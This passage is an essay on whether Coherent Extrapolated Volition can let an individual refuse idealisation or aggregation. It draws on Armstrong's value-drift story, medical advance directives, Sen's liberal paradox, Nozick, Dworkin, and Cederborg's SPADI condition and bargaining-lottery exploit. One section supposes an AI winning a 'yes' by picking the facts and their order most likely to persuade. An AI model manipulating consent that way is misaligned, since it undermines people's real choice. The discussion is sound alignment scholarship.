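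CEV gets a mixed result on Enoch's test because Yudkowsky wants it to serve two purposes. The first is to help people, and correcting their mistakes fits that purpose, since Fred wants a diamond and not a particular box. The second is to "keep humankind ultimately in charge of its own destiny". Consulting people who do not exist fits this purpose less well, which may be why he hopes direct votes will eventually take over. A woman who refuses wants to be in charge of her own life now, and acting on a prediction about an improved version of her can't give her that.

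### Seven Armstrongs

People may want to improve and still reject where the improvements lead. In his "Mahatma Armstrong" story, Armstrong imagines seven successive versions of himself:

1. Armstrong 1 wants to be more altruistic and to value other humans more.
2. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and cares more about animals.
3. Armstrong 3 sees no reason to rank humans above animals, so he extends his altruism equally to all sentient creatures.
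4. Armstrong 4 finds sentience too poorly defined and includes all living things.
5. Armstrong 5 thinks of viruses, finds life poorly defined too, and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
6. Armstrong 6 concludes that there is beauty in everything and values everything.
7. Armstrong 7 is distressed that animals eat each other and destroy valuable rocks. He decides to try to destroy all life and preserve the remaining objects in a world without change.

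Each version of Armstrong chooses the next, but the first would be horrified by the last. Armstrong claims only that such a drift is possible, and he wants his initial values to dominate when they conflict greatly with later ones. He gives Armstrong 7 no credit for being descended from him, because torture could also make him accept any values. An imagined critic objects that the path Armstrong wanted to follow leads here. Armstrong thanks the critic for the warning and says he must now want a different path, though he isn't sure whether to give up becoming more altruistic, changing his own motives or learning more.

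His readers found weaknesses in the story. One pointed out that a blurred boundary around sentience does not make all living things equally sentient, so a cleverer Armstrong 4 would have reasoned differently. Another compared Armstrong 1 to an eighteenth-century white man who opposes rights for black people because women might ask for them next. A conclusion can look monstrous to someone who has not followed the steps leading to it, so this reader would give Armstrong 1 no vote on the result until he has gone through all the arguments.

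Another suggestion was to let Armstrong 1 argue with Armstrong 7 and stop the extrapolation where Armstrong 1 is no longer convinced. But another reader asked how the AI would tell an argument from hypnosis or clever manipulation. Someone else worried that a committed racist would never accept a version of his values without the racism, and proposed letting the extrapolation go only two or three steps beyond what the person can approve, to leave some room for growth. In an imagined exchange in one comment, a user shows the AI the story as an example of what not to do, and the AI asks him to identify the first forbidden step. He isn't smart enough to do this, so he asks to be made a little smarter, and the AI asks him which upgrades are safe.

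These objections matter a great deal if Armstrong 1 is deciding what humanity should value, but less if he only wants to opt out. He could be wrong about Armstrong 7 and still be entitled to say that Armstrong 7 does not speak for him. Limiting the size of each step is not enough to protect him, because every step in the story looks small. The AI would have to measure the distance from Armstrong 1, as Yudkowsky suggests, and let Armstrong 1 say how far is too far.

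### Instructions left for another self

Doctors and courts already have to choose between different versions of the same person. An advance directive is an instruction about medical treatment that someone gives in case they later become unable to decide. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets adults refuse treatments in advance, and a valid refusal that fits the circumstances generally binds their doctors. The Act does not let them demand a treatment in the same way.

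In a Ulysses contract, a person asks others in advance to override his later protests. Ulysses told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore him when he heard the Sirens and begged to be released. A man with bipolar disorder might likewise ask his doctors, while he is well, to treat him during his next manic episode even if he insists that nothing is wrong.

A person's earlier wishes may not always deserve priority. Suppose a woman signs a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she develops dementia. Years later, she has dementia and seems to enjoy every day. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin argued for following the earlier wishes in such cases. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that this neglects the patient's current interests.

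CEV differs from all these cases because the self that overrules the refusal has never existed. Ulysses and the man with bipolar disorder both gave actual orders. If the man had never signed a Ulysses contract, but would have had he been wiser, his doctors would not have one. An actual request can also settle a case that a prediction would leave open. Enoch describes a weak-willed Christian Scientist who panics when facing death and asks for a transfusion, against his deepest commitments. Enoch thinks the doctors should clearly give it to him, though perhaps for reasons other than his sovereignty. He is not sure what they should do if the same man is unconscious but would have given in had he been awake.

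People could make Ulysses contracts with an AI. Someone who knows that she panics in hospitals could ask it to ignore any refusal she makes there, and overruling her would then be much less paternalistic. She could also instruct it not to extrapolate her, and to disregard any improved version of her who disagrees. Armstrong's wish that his initial values should dominate is close to this second instruction.

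If the woman really did learn more and changed her mind, she could cancel the instruction. Until then, her better informed self exists only in a prediction, so the instruction does not bind that self. This answers the objection that it is perverse to let a less informed self bind a better informed one. The objection arises because an ordinary advance directive protects people after they lose the ability to decide, whereas this one would apply when the AI predicts that they would decide better.

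### Correcting the facts and then accepting a refusal

As a compromise, the AI could correct the factual errors behind a refusal but let a refusal of idealisation stand. Similarly, the solicitor in the earlier example could warn his client that her brother is bankrupt and that his creditors would take the house, and then write down whatever she tells him.

Correcting someone's factual mistakes is already a small idealisation, because "knew more" is one of the idealising conditions. Whether she can object depends on how the AI corrects them. If it tells her the facts, she can think them through and decide whether to change her mind. If it predicts what she would say after hearing them and acts on that, it replaces her answer with its own prediction, which is what she refused.

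The AI would also have to separate facts from values. The Christian Scientist believes that God forbids transfusions. If the AI is confident that there is no God, it could class her belief as a factual error, remove it from its model of her and find that she consents. An AI that corrected only the facts could therefore remove what matters most to her. Even supposing that she would not hold her religion if she were rational, Enoch sees a moral difference between her and the man who fears needles.

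Attitudes to risk are just as hard to classify. Suppose Ines refuses a treatment that has a 90 per cent chance of adding 20 healthy years to her life and a 10 per cent chance of taking away 30. On average, she would gain 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 30 = 15 years. She might refuse because she thinks the chance of harm is above 40 per cent, where the average gain disappears. Or she might know the true odds but mind each lost year more than six times as much as she values a gained one, since 0.9 × 20 is six times 0.1 × 30. The first reason is a factual mistake and the second is a value, but both lead to the same refusal. If the AI assumed everybody weighs gains and losses equally, it would treat her caution as an error.

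The AI can ask Ines what she thinks the odds are, which may settle this case. But if its programmers let it overrule factual mistakes and not values, they have to tell it how to tell the two apart in every other case. A procedure designed to find agreement will find more of it if it classes disagreements as mistakes.

The compromise becomes consistent if the AI never has to classify Ines's refusal. The AI tells her what it thinks she ought to know, and she decides what to make of it. It still needs a view about which facts are relevant, but that view determines only what it tells her, not whether her refusal counts. This version applies Yudkowsky's rule for friends to the superintelligence, which he wanted to exempt.

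Some mistaken refusals would then stand, because people may distrust the AI or decline to listen. The Fred who won't discuss whether the diamond is in box B would get the empty box. The AI would also need some test of whether a person is able to decide, since infants and some people with dementia are not. The talk *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent* presents studies in which ordinary people considered consent valid if the person was capable of making autonomous decisions, even when the decision itself was neither rational nor authentic. That supports testing whether people can decide instead of judging what they decide. But the studies are about consent, and people might apply a stricter standard to a refusal that could kill someone.

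An AI that may talk to people but not overrule them could still get a "yes" by choosing the facts and the order most likely to persuade them. This is the same worry the reader had about hypnosis. Its programmers could require the AI to include the facts that favour refusing, and to stop when the person says she has heard enough. Yudkowsky's fear that a CEV that argued with people would hurt them is another reason to keep these conversations short.

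If Ines understands the facts and still refuses, overruling her for her own good is hard paternalism, however confident the AI is that she would change her mind. The AI might instead overrule her because leaving her out would harm other people. That would not be paternalism, and the justification would no longer be that she would agree on reflection.

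## Can a collective rule guarantee each person a protected sphere?

Enoch's salt example assumes that he has the last word on his own dinner, whatever his daughter prefers. A protected sphere is the set of matters on which one person has the last word. If everyone's sphere included whether the AI's rules apply to them, anyone could stay out without persuading others, even if they would change their mind on reflection. But giving several people such spheres can conflict with the very modest principle that a group should not reject what all its members prefer.

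### Abstention and exemption as conditions

Take a rule F that turns a list of preferences, one entry per person, into an outcome. Person i abstains if the outcome stays the same whatever i's preferences are:

F(R₁, …, Rᵢ, …, Rₙ) = F(R₁, …, Rᵢ′, …, Rₙ) for every Rᵢ and Rᵢ′

Here Rᵢ stands for the preferences person i actually has, and Rᵢ′ for any others i might have had. Exemption is instead a condition on the outcome. The outcome is divided into parts, where xᵢ is what happens to person i. The baseline bᵢ is the situation i ends up in if exempt. Person i has an exemption if xᵢ = bᵢ whenever i refuses, whatever the others prefer. Choosing the baseline is a separate, difficult problem.

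A person can have either of these without the other. Suppose seven neighbours vote on whether all seven must wear health monitors. Three are in favour and four against, so the proposal would fail. But two of the opponents want nothing to do with the vote and hand in blank slips, so it passes by three votes to two, and all seven have to wear monitors.

| What the two objectors have | Vote | Who has to wear a monitor |
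|---|---|---|
| A vote only | Fails, 3 to 4 | Nobody |
| Neither a vote nor an exemption | Passes, 3 to 2 | All seven |
| An exemption only | Passes, 3 to 2 | The other five |
| Both | Fails, 3 to 4 | Nobody |

By abstaining, the two objectors bring about the outcome they oppose and have to live with it. An exemption protects them, but if they still abstain, the two remaining opponents have to wear monitors. Exempt people who can still vote could also vote for burdens they would never bear, so a designer might let people vote only on rules that would apply to them.

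One person opting out among billions would hardly ever change the result. But people who refuse CEV would probably share other views, such as a distrust of machines that rearrange people's lives. If millions of them withdrew at once, the AI would find noticeably less opposition to such machines.

### The prude, the lewd man and the book

An exemption makes a person decisive over certain pairs of options, which means the collective must rank each pair as that person does. If Cai has an exemption, he is decisive between a rule that covers Ada, Ben and Cai and the same rule covering only Ada and Ben.

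The economist Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that even a little decisiveness can conflict with unanimity. He began with the complaint that majority voting is illiberal. If you want pink walls and most of your neighbours want them white, a liberal society should let you have pink. Sen then considered three conditions on a procedure for making collective choices:

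1. It works for any preferences people might have (unrestricted domain).
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, it does not choose the second (the weak Pareto principle).
3. At least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of options (minimal liberalism).

No procedure satisfies all three. Sen's example has a prude, a lewd man and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel. The prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man wants to read it, but would rather the prude read it.

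| | Prude | Lewd man |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Nobody reads | Prude reads |
| Second choice | Prude reads | Lewd man reads |
| Last choice | Lewd man reads | Nobody reads |

Suppose each man is decisive about whether he himself reads the book. The prude would rather have nobody read it than read it himself, so the group must rank "nobody reads" above "prude reads". The lewd man would rather read it himself than have nobody read it, so the group must rank "lewd man reads" above "nobody reads". Both men prefer "prude reads" to "lewd man reads", so the group must rank them in that order. Each option now ranks below another, so the procedure cannot choose any of them without breaking a condition.

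The proof also works when the two spheres have no option in common. Suppose Ada is decisive over w and x, and Ben over y and z. Ada ranks the four options z, w, x, y from best to worst, and Ben ranks them x, y, z, w. The group must put w above x because Ada does, x above y because both do, y above z because Ben does, and z above w because both do, which is again a cycle. If both are decisive over the same pair, a conflict arises whenever they disagree about it. Adding more people does not remove the conflict if they share the preferences on which Ada and Ben agree.

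An AI could avoid the deadlock by applying the conditions one at a time, but the result would then depend on the order. If it applies the spheres first, the prude rules out reading the book himself, and the lewd man rules out the outcome in which nobody reads it. The lewd man therefore reads it, although both would prefer that the prude read it.

If the AI applies unanimity first, it rules out the lewd man reading the book, because both men would rather the prude read it. The prude then uses his protected sphere to refuse, and nobody reads it. The lewd man ends up with his last choice, because his reading was ruled out in favor of the prude's, which never happens.

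CEV first looks for agreement, which need not be unanimous. If the AI checked an exemption only at the end, the exemption could undo an arrangement for which someone else had already given something up.

*A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) points out that the men's spheres are not independent, since at most one of them can read the book. It suggests a model in which each person has their own world that nobody else can alter. But a second copy of the book would not end the conflict, because each man cares what the other reads. Both could still prefer that only the prude read it rather than only the lewd man, while their separate choices led to only the lewd man reading it.

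### Waiving a right, or voting on less

The philosopher Allan Gibbard replied to Sen in 1974 by making rights alienable, so that their holders can give them up. Karni's *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* describes the approach as giving each person an alienable right over certain options. The prude has a reason to give up his right not to read the book, because if he uses it, the lewd man will use his own right and read it, and the prude minds that more than reading it himself. Gibbard's procedure therefore treats the prude's right as waived, and the prude reads the book. Both men prefer this to what they would get by insisting on their rights.

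Such a procedure infers the prude's waiver from his preferences, without asking him. An AI could similarly predict how others would respond to a woman's exemption, conclude that she would do better without it, and cancel it, again relying on hypothetical consent. She would be safer if only an actual waiver counted. Under that rule, the prude could offer to read the book if the lewd man left it alone, though each would then be tempted to cheat.

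Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights should limit the options a group chooses from, not determine how it ranks them. People exercise their rights first, which fixes some features of the world, and the group then chooses only among the options that remain. The prude decides not to read the book and the lewd man decides to read it, which leaves the group nothing to vote on.

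The economist Kotaro Suzumura traces a series of later accounts, which describe rights as permitted moves in a game, to this passage of Nozick's. If there are two copies of the book, the prude does better by not reading and the lewd man does better by reading, whatever the other does. When each makes his best move, they reach a result that both like less than the reverse, in which only the prude reads. Nozick's approach therefore can't guarantee that a group will avoid an outcome everyone likes less than an available alternative, though it leaves the two men free to make an agreement.

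Nozick's view also handles a problem that arises even without the Pareto principle. Suppose Ada and Ben may each paint their own wall white or pink. Ada wants hers to match Ben's, and Ben wants his to differ from Ada's. If both walls are white, Ben would rather have pink. If he changes his, Ada would rather have pink too. Ben would then rather go back to white, and once he did, so would Ada. If a group had to rank all four combinations and let each person's preference decide the colour of their own wall, the ranking would be a cycle. On Nozick's view, nobody has to rank them. Ada and Ben may keep repainting, but neither can complain that the other chose the colour of their wall.

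*The effect of unconditional preferences on Sen's paradox* shows that, without the Pareto principle, there are no cycles if people's preferences are unconditional in a suitable sense. Under a stronger condition, that people's preferences about their own private attributes are independent of all other attributes, there are no cycles even with the Pareto principle. The stronger condition has to rule out the prude's preferences in the two-copy case as well as Ada's wish to match. The prude never wants to read the book, whatever the lewd man does, but he would read it to keep the lewd man from reading it.

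Nozick's order would appeal to someone who refuses CEV because the AI would remove the option "this rule applies to her" before looking for agreement, and no majority could restore it. But Yudkowsky's objection to starting with individuals applies here, because the programmers would have to decide in advance what belongs in each person's sphere.

### Preferences about other people's lives

Donald Saari and Anne Petron show that one can also escape Sen's theorem by giving people smaller spheres, making them decisive only where their choices do not impose "strong negative externalities" on others. They interpret Sen's cycles as signs that one person's choice creates difficulties for someone else.

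Whether this helps an objector depends on what counts as a difficulty. Smoke from a neighbour's bonfire is a good reason to limit his right to light it, but the prude's distress at what another man is reading is a weaker reason to limit that man's right to read. If strong disapproval were enough to override a right, an objector would lose her exemption when others most wanted to interfere with her.

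*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) uses a condition called Liberalism that applies only when the options differ in utility for one person and nobody else. This condition is compatible with a version of the Pareto principle, since nobody else has a stake in such choices. In one of the paper's results, the two hold together exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities and a further condition on attitudes to uncertainty is met. But neither man in Sen's example would have a protected sphere, because each one's reading affects how satisfied the other is. More generally, one other person could shrink someone's sphere just by caring about what she did.

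The alternative is to keep the protected spheres intact and disregard some preferences. Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about one's own life, from external preferences, about how someone else lives or is treated. He argued that counting external preferences lets some people count for more than others, because they get a say in other people's lives as well as their own.

If the AI ignores external preferences, it counts only the prude's wish not to read the book and the lewd man's wish to read it. It no longer counts the prude's preference for reading the book over letting the lewd man have it, so the unanimous preference that completed the cycle is gone. The lewd man reads the book, and both get what they want for themselves.

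The same filter would free Cai from the majority vote. The rule works equally well for Ada and Ben whether or not it applies to him, so their votes to include him express external preferences. Removing those votes leaves only Cai's, so he stays out without anyone having to give him a special right.

Setting aside every external preference would go too far, though. It would exclude a mother's wish for her child to recover, the wish of Arbital's small minority to stop people hurting animals, and a majority's wish to respect Cai's freedom. Infants in a CEV also depend heavily on what other people want for them. The economist John Harsanyi proposed excluding only antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. That would keep the mother's wish and exclude the lewd man's pleasure in the prude's discomfort.

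But a filter for malice does not catch people who interfere out of kindness. The nine people who want to free a woman from her religion love her. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) distinguishes what is in a person's interest from what the person prefers, and calls someone nonpaternalistic if their preferences are consonant with their own interest and with other people's preferences. This distinction would catch the nine, who care about the woman's interest but go against her preference. An objector needs protection from people like them at least as much as from people who hate her.

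Sorting preferences is also difficult. A man who wants to live in a devout village might want company at prayers, which concerns his own life, or want his neighbours to be devout. He may not know how much of his wish comes from each. An AI that filtered his preferences would face the same kind of problem as one trying to separate Ines's factual mistakes from her attitude to risk.

In "Laundering Preferences" (1986), the political theorist Robert Goodin defended filtering preferences before counting them. A bill of rights instead blocks certain results after the count. Filtering protects Cai only if the AI classifies Ada's and Ben's wishes correctly. Blocking results protects him regardless of what they want or why, but someone has to list the results to block.

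### Would idealisation make people less meddlesome?

Idealisation might do some of this filtering by itself. Suppose the prude rates reading the book himself at −2, the lewd man reading it at −5, and nobody reading it at 0. Most of the −5 comes from a false belief that the book makes its readers violent. Once the AI corrects this belief, he rates the lewd man's reading at only −1. He still has an external preference, but he now minds the lewd man's reading less than his own, so the two men no longer agree that the prude should be the one to read the book, and the cycle disappears. Either man could end the cycle by coming to care more about his own reading than about the other's.

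People may also want to be less censorious. The prude could then leave his wish about other people's reading out of his volition, as Fred does with his hatred.

Idealisation could also strengthen people's preferences about how others live. A prude who became more caring might worry more about the lewd man's soul, and his −5 could become −8. The large ideals that Armstrong expects extrapolation to bring out are often about how everyone should live. The goodwill that Yudkowsky hopes for would remove the lewd man's spite, but it might make the nine friends more determined to free the woman from her religion.

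Even weak external preferences can outweigh one person's strong objection if enough people hold them. Suppose applying a rule to a woman has a utility of −1,000 for her and 0.000001 for each of eight billion other people. An AI that added these up would count 8,000 in favour of including her, and the rule would apply. If idealisation made everyone else a hundred times less interested in her life, their total would fall to 80 and she would be free of the rule. If it made them only five times less interested, the total would be 1,600 and she would still be bound. CEV does not simply add up utilities, but it does give weight to how many people hold a preference as well as how strongly they hold it.

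### Sen's theorem and the training of AI models

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies Sen's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's comparisons of its answers. He concludes that no democratic version of this method can respect every user's private ethical preferences.

Mishra's example has two raters and three outputs about a political party. Output 1 says the party is fascist, output 2 says it is not, and output 3 says its agenda is complicated. Rater A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. He argues that respecting the raters' preferences means ranking output 3 above output 1 and output 2 above output 3, and that this leads to an inconsistency.

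With the rankings given, the example does not reproduce Sen's cycle. The result is the ordinary ranking 2, 3, 1, and the raters cannot both prefer another output to 2, because it is B's first choice. To reproduce the cycle, B would have to rank the outputs 1, 2, 3. He would then prefer that the model take either side rather than stay neutral, while agreeing with A that the party is more fascist than not. The faulty example does not affect the theorem, but natural cases are harder to find than Mishra suggests.

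He also claims that any model trained this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect. Sen's theorem guarantees only that some combination of preferences will cause a conflict, and a particular group of users may not have such a combination. What a model tells everybody about a political party is also hardly a private matter for one rater. In Mishra's other example, which is closer to a protected sphere, a pupil using a classroom assistant does not want to encounter language they consider racist.

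Mishra recommends building models for particular groups of users and requiring developers to disclose their voting rules. Separate models would work for the pupil, because different classrooms can use different assistants. They would be less help with CEV, where a single AI acts on the world everyone shares.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject that starting point. They list antisocial preferences among the problems of aligning AI with what people want, and favor many AI systems, each following standards that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. A standard could reserve certain choices to each person without anyone having to combine people's preferences about those choices. The negotiators would still have to decide how to treat a person who rejected every proposed standard.

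### Can one person withhold a society's consent?

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask how to derive a society's consent from its members' consent. In their model, each person gives every option a utility and approves the options that reach a personal threshold. The procedure then returns the options that have society's consent, which could be all, some or none. Someone else later decides which of the permitted options to carry out.

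Dong and colleagues consider three reasons for blocking an option, the simplest being that too few people approve of it. They prove that a fixed approval threshold is the only kind of procedure that judges each option independently of the others, treats people alike, treats options alike if everyone values them equally, and never starts blocking an option because one more person approves of it. With a threshold of 90 per cent, an option could pass even if a united tenth of the population disapproved of it.

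A second reason is that an option burdens a minority disproportionately. For this they adapt a method by the economist Hervé Moulin and call the result the disapproval veto core. A group of s people out of n can block an option if they all disapprove of it and the share of options they all prefer to it is greater than 1 − s/n. Thirty people out of a hundred, for example, could block an option they all disapproved of if they all preferred more than 70 per cent of the options to it. Moulin had shown that no procedure can give minorities more veto power than this in general without sometimes blocking every option.

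The method can permit options that hardly anybody wants. Dong and colleagues tested it on nine surveys about political elections, and in the median case only 4 per cent of voters approved of the least popular option it permitted. They therefore propose an approval-weighted version, which compares the number of objectors with the number of people who approve of the option. This version never permits an option that fewer than half approve of, and it gives small minorities only slightly more power than before.

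The remaining reason to block an option is that a decisively better one exists. If at least one option has everybody's approval, society should not consent to any option that somebody disapproves of. Dong and colleagues call this exclusive unanimity and construct a procedure that combines it with a majority threshold and the approval-weighted veto.

A lone objector can do much more under some of these methods than under others. Suppose she disapproves of the option she ranks last and everyone else approves of it.

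| Method | When she can block it |
|---|---|
| Majority threshold, with three or more people | Never |
| Disapproval veto core | If there are more options than people |
| Approval-weighted veto core | If there are at least as many options as people |
| Exclusive unanimity | If everybody approves of some other option |

With ten people and ten options, she prefers 90 per cent of the options to her last choice. The disapproval veto core requires more than 90 per cent, so she cannot veto that choice. With eleven options, she prefers about 91 per cent and can veto it. Among eight billion people, she would need more than eight billion options.

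When Cai does succeed, she blocks the option for everyone. None of these methods gives her a personal exemption, though one could try to create exemptions by listing a separate option for each set of people the rule could apply to. With ten people and one rule, that makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 options, 512 of which apply the rule to Cai.

Suppose Cai disapproves of all 512 options that include him but does not care who else the rule applies to. He then prefers exactly half the options to any one that includes him. To block an option, he must prefer 90 per cent of the options to it, so he cannot block any of them. If he also cared who else was included and ranked all 1,024 options without ties, he could block his bottom 102. The method therefore gives him some power only if he has preferences about other people's inclusion, and even then he could not block the other 410 options that include him.

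Exclusive unanimity would protect Cai better. If all ten people approved of applying the rule to everyone except him, their approval would rule out every option he disapproves of. But any of the other nine could prevent this by withholding approval.

Such general agreement is more common in some settings than others. In one of the datasets, people ranked four AI-generated responses to an ethical prompt and could mark any of them as unacceptable. At least one response had everyone's approval in 175 of 319 cases. None of the nine election surveys contained an option that everyone approved of. Cai can count less on finding such an option as the group gets larger and more varied.

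## Can an AI that does what a group wants leave one member alone?

Most of the methods that Dong and colleagues compare give a lone objector little power over an option that everybody else approves of. Thomas Cederborg, who writes about which goals would be safe to give a very powerful AI, argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) that no method can protect her as long as the AI's purpose is to do what a group wants. An alignment target is the goal that designers are trying to give an AI.

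Cederborg uses the term Group AI for any AI that one could describe as doing what a group wants. The term covers every version of CEV and the majority-vote AI that Elon Musk once recommended in a tweet. Cederborg assumes that the AI does exactly what its designers intended, and he worries about what would then happen to individuals.

His alternative is a condition called Self Preference Adoption Decision Influence (SPADI). An AI meets it if each person whose wishes it draws on has meaningful influence over which preferences about that person the AI adopts. Suppose Ada wants Cai to live under her rule. SPADI gives Cai a say in whether the AI adopts that wish at all. An ordinary vote among eight billion people gives him the same tiny influence over his own life as over everybody else's. Ada would have the same say over wishes about her, so Cai would not be getting special treatment.

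Cederborg considers SPADI necessary but far from sufficient. He thinks almost anyone without special influence over an AI project should oppose it if the AI clearly lacks SPADI, but an AI that has SPADI could still be dangerous. He also concedes that it will often be unclear whether a design has SPADI, because "meaningful" is not a precise amount.

### Dave's knuckles

Dave likes to crack his knuckles. Everyone else wants the AI to change him so that he stops liking it, and Dave wants to stay as he is.

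A Group AI has to change Dave. Humanity's wish could hardly be clearer, and an AI that refused to carry it out would be doing what Dave wants instead of what the group wants. Another way of counting people's wishes would make little difference. Dave loses a majority vote, and he also loses under Yudkowsky's rule that a "no" should be easier than a "yes", because one strong refusal is very little disagreement among eight billion people.

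An AI with SPADI has to leave Dave alone, because the others' wish is about his own tastes and he does not want the AI to adopt it. It would be hard to call his influence meaningful if it were too weak to matter even here. The same AI cannot both change Dave and leave him as he is, so Cederborg concludes that no version of humanity's CEV can have SPADI.

The problem remains even if the extrapolation is correct and everybody, including Dave, would feel exactly the same after years of reflection. Like the Cai who refuses on principle, Dave is then threatened only by aggregation, because idealisation leaves his wishes unchanged. His habit is trivial, but the argument would be the same if everyone else wanted to change his religion.

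### Extrapolating a person and extrapolating a group

Cederborg thinks an AI that does what a group wants sounds safe only because people confuse groups with individuals. When an AI extrapolates Dave, it starts from one mind and tries, perhaps badly, to work out what he would want. When it extrapolates humanity, it combines billions of minds into a single set of wishes that may not belong to any of them. What "humanity" wants then depends partly on the rule the AI uses to combine them.

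Cederborg compares humanity and its members to a person and that person's cells. Suppose Steve, on reflection, would want to move his mind into a computer and leave his body behind. An AI that served Steve faithfully would let all his cells die. Nobody would think it had failed Steve, because a person and a cell are different kinds of thing. Cederborg thinks an AI could likewise serve humanity faithfully and be terrible for individual humans.

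The comparison shows that what is good for a whole may be bad for its parts, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely this is with people. Steve's cells have no wishes for him to consider, while humanity's wishes come from human beings, most of whom have friends and relatives who want them to be well.

In the discussion below his 2025 post, Cederborg argues that supporters of a Group AI are either imagining that humanity has a will of its own, separate from any rule for combining people's wishes, or they have to choose such a rule. He considers the first a confusion and claims that choosing a rule will lead to a result that is extremely bad for individuals. He is right that they have to choose a rule. He examines several, but it is harder to establish that every rule is that dangerous.

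### Majorities and fixations

A Condorcet rule chooses the option that would beat every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. If 51 people out of 100 have the same first choice, that option wins each vote by at least 51 to 49, and the AI carries it out regardless of how it affects the other 49. The rule doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so this happens even if the 49 hate the option far more than the 51 like it.

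An AI that counted how strongly people feel might protect the 49. It would need to put everyone's utilities on a common scale, for example by variance normalisation. The AI adjusts each person's utilities so that their average across the options is 0 and their variance, the average squared distance from that average, is 1. It then adds up everyone's utilities for each option and chooses the option with the highest total.

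Cederborg objects that this favours a person who values only one option. With 26 options, someone who likes half of them and dislikes the other half equally has utilities of 1 and −1, a gap of 2 between best and worst. Someone who wants a single option and is indifferent between the rest has a utility of 5 for that option and −0.2 for each of the other 25, a gap of 5.2. The second person can outweigh two opponents with evenly split utilities, but not three.

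With N options, his favourite has a utility of √(N − 1), so his influence grows with the number of options. With 10²² options, that utility is about 10¹¹. Eight billion people with evenly split utilities can contribute a total of at most 2 × 8 billion = 1.6 × 10¹⁰ against him, so he outweighs them by a factor of about six. An AI planning the whole future could easily have that many options, since 74 yes-or-no questions produce that many. If two people were fixated on different options, the other eight billion could only choose between those two.

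Few people are this fixated. If he were equally happy with 40 of the 10²² options, his advantage would shrink to about 1.58 × 10¹⁰, and eight billion united opponents would narrowly defeat him. But the rule also gives little influence to someone who only wants to be left alone. Suppose she cares only about whether some policy is applied to her, and half the options apply it. Her utilities are then evenly split, so they differ by 2, the smallest difference this scale allows, and she would have more influence if she were obsessed with one exact version of the future.

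### Bargaining over a lottery that never happens

The parliamentary model on Arbital is meant to protect minorities better than a majority vote does. Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2009 for people who are unsure which moral theory is right, and Arbital later applied it to CEV. Cederborg calls the result Parliamentarian CEV (PCEV). Each person has a delegate who represents their extrapolated self, and the delegates bargain and vote on what the AI should do.

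The voters have to bargain as if a lottery would settle the vote. If 1 per cent of them vote for an option, they all treat it as having a 1 per cent chance of happening, although the AI will actually choose the option with the most votes. This rule gives small minorities some bargaining power. Cederborg points out in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) that without the rule, any solid majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else. But the rule also gives power to people who want to do harm.

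A reader of that post suggested explaining this with five people, a cake and a spanking. Suppose the cake has five slices, each worth 1 to whoever eats it. Four of the people want everyone to have a slice, while the fifth would most like to spank the others, which is worth −10 to each of them. If they don't reach a deal, he has a one in five chance of getting his way, so each of the others expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2. They would rather let him have the whole cake, which leaves them with 0. They would even accept losing the cake and getting a mild smack worth −1. He would agree to that if he prefers it to a one in five chance of the full spanking.

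Now suppose the fifth person is harmless and only wants all the cake. Without a deal, each of the others expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so none would give up more than a fifth of a slice. The sadist does better because the others fear him.

Cederborg's own example has a small number of fanatics who think everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst punishment an AI can devise. The fanatics would trade a small chance of this for a large chance of a lesser punishment. The heretics' delegates are so afraid of the worst punishment that they vote for the lesser one, which could still be horrific. Every delegate represents their person perfectly. If the heretics' delegates had ignored the imaginary lottery and voted together, the fanatics would have lost.

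In another version, half the heretics are willing to convert. The fanatics agree to spare them if they vote to punish the half who refuse. This is worrying for anyone who wants to stay out of a collective scheme, because the people who might have defended her can protect themselves by abandoning her.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky accepted the objection to the lottery in a note he added to Arbital in 2023. He supposes that 1 per cent of people are trolls who sincerely want to create Hell for everyone but themselves, and that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. The lottery's expected value for everybody else is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, which is slightly worse than getting nothing, so the trolls can demand the entire future in exchange for not creating Hell.

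The size of the problem depends on how many trolls there are and how much harm they threaten. In the table, Heaven is worth 1 to everyone else, and they value any deal in proportion to the share of resources they keep.

| Share of trolls | Badness of their threat | What others expect from the lottery | Most that others would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 (they only want the resources) | 0.99 | 1% |
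| 1% | 1 | 0.98 | 2% |
| 1% | 50 | 0.49 | 51% |
| 1% | 100 | −0.01 | Everything |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.99 | About 1% |

Yudkowsky writes that this is more than enough reason not to start negotiations from such a lottery. He adds that anyone who cannot reliably see the problem and protest, possibly including himself, "is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV". He also thinks CEV probably wasn't something present-day humans should attempt anyway. But in his note he rejects only one way of setting up the bargaining, and does not accept that every Group AI is bad for its members.

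### Are there enough fanatics to matter?

One commenter on the 2023 post doubted that fanatics would cause much trouble in practice. The commenter argued that they are rare, and that people who call for eternal torture are confused and would probably change their minds on reflection. Fanatics are also so unpopular, in the commenter's view, that the designers could exclude them without starting a war over the AI's goals. The commenter added that minds designed for happiness might not be capable of much more suffering than joy, which would make the threats less frightening.

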